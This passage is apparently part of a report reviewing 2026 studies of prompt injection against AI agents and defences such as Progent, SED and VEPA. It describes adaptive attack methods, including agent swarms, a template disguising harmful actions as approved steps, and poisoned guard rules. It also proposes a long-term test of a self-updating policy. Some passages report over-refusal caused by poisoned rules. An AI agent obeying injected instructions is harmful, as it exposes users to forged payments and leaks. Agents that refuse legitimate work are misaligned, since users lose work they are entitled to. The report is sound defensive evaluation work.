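Models have become harder to hijack since 2025, but stronger attackers have largely kept up. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents in eight teams that shared notes while searching for an injection that worked. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the test, resisted in 66 scenarios. Three older Gemini models resisted in one to ten, and three open-weight models in one each.

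The result also depended on the attacker's model. When the attacker had up to 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios if the attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 87 if the attacker also used Gemini 4 Argon. A test result can therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the defence has not changed.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model for these tests. They also counted any unrelated tool call as a success, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The model may have been less likely to refuse such calls than to refuse theft. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with the protections on, their attack succeeded in six of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with 25 attempts each. An existing adaptive attack succeeded in two.

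The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller than in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Checks in ordinary code have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. The only one of nine defensive setups that held checked each response in application code before the user received it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Catching leaks this way is probably easier than judging a payment, because the code can search for known secrets.

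Progent also remained effective in the test by Narisetty and colleagues, where it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and only 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that described the harmful action as a routine, approved step, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The test did not include attacks that use only permitted actions, as the forged Northgate invoice would if the policy allowed payments to any account.

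An adaptive test at the office should include that case. The testers should know the policy and the detector's instructions, and see the outcome of each attempt. They should report the share of scenarios they broke after one, ten and a hundred attempts, since a single percentage doesn't show how persistent the attacker had to be. After the developers fix the weaknesses, the testers should try new attacks, as Apollo did when it retested auto mode.

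Testers should also attack what the system learns, and count refused requests as well as successful attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the paper that introduced SED, reports that SED reduced both fixed and adaptive attacks while largely preserving useful work. The over-refusal was discovered only when Noor and Jiang poisoned SED's rules.

### Testing the loop over months

None of these tests shows what happens to a policy after a year of automatic updates. To find out, an office with twelve months of traces could run the following test:

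1. Build the first detector and policy from the first three months.
2. Replay the other nine months in order, with simulated attacks added at a known rate. The system decides on each week's actions before it receives any feedback about them.
3. Release feedback when it would really have arrived. A complaint about a blocked payment might come the same day, and news of a forged one six weeks later.
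4. Let the tuner update the policy after each week.
5. Repeat the whole run with 5%, 10% and 20% of the feedback reversed. In one set of runs the errors are random, and in another they all favour the same bad rule.
6. After every update, rerun the fixed must-block and must-allow cases.
7. Run the first policy over the same nine months with no updates.

The last step matters because a tuner can improve on its starting policy in some months and still do more harm overall than leaving the policy alone. Suppose the tuner saves €300 a month in blocked work but lets through one additional forged payment of €1,840 every three months. The forgeries cost about €613 a month, so the office would do better with the frozen policy.

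The office should report results separately for each month, because an average over the whole run can hide a late decline. It should also find the rate of false feedback at which the tuner stops beating the frozen policy. If that rate is 5% and staff approve bad payments more often than that, the tuner isn't ready.

Recorded traffic can't show how an agent would have reacted to a block that never happened, so some sessions need to run in a simulated environment.

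No published test appears to combine all of these parts. The closest is Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation of VEPA, in which each guard classified new cases, received feedback on half of them and updated before the next round. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels at random, VEPA finished with an F1 score of about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. When they corrupted only the feedback about prompt injections, VEPA reached 0.83 and the best alternative reached 0.81.

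Updates also spoiled some earlier successes. Among cases that every method had handled correctly at first, VEPA later got 3.8% wrong, AGrail 7.5% and LiSA 8.5%. If VEPA's rate applied to 100 must-block cases, its updates would create about four new misses.

Several features of the test limit what it says about a real office:

- Nguyen and colleagues shuffled benchmark cases into random order, so the stream has no seasons, new tools or gradual changes in work.
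- About half of the cases were dangerous.
- The scores with random errors cover only the actions to which one of VEPA's active rules applied.
- The score in each round includes all earlier rounds, which would soften any late decline.
- The fixed comparison was a language model with no memory, not a frozen copy of VEPA's own policy.

Other studies each cover one part of the design. Kim and colleagues tested LiSA with false reports, but not on traffic in time order. *DRIFT* (2025) compares fixed and updated policies within single tasks. Its fixed policy reduced the attack success rate to 2.14% but prevented the agent from completing many tasks. Updating the policy let the agent complete some of those tasks with little loss of security. Noor and Jiang followed SED after the poisoning and found that request completion recovered to only about 60–65% during harmless use, and that requests to add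 several people at once were still affected.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most existing evidence comes from developers, who have real traffic and full access to the system but also choose the test cases, which can bias the results. Outside tests reduce some of that bias but usually rely on artificial tasks. Only data from deployed systems can show how often dangerous actions occur and whether a policy drifts, and this is the scarcest kind of evidence.

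| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Where it exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer test | False alarms on real work, and the effect of each part of the system | The developer chooses the cases and what to publish | Anthropic's tests of auto mode, OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, and most research systems, including VEPA by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Commissioned test | Whether outsiders with their own attacks can break the system | The client sets the scope, and the attacks may be fixed | Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios for Anthropic |
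| Independent benchmark | Weaknesses the developer did not look for, and comparisons between systems | Artificial tasks, often small samples and older versions | AmPermBench by Ji and colleagues, the Progent test by Narisetty and colleagues, and the 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues |
| Field data | Real harm, real attack rates, users' habits and drift | Nobody counts the harm that nobody notices, and users choose their own settings | Flagged sessions and counts of allow-rules from Anthropic, and two months of updates at Sangfor, but no long-term study of drift |
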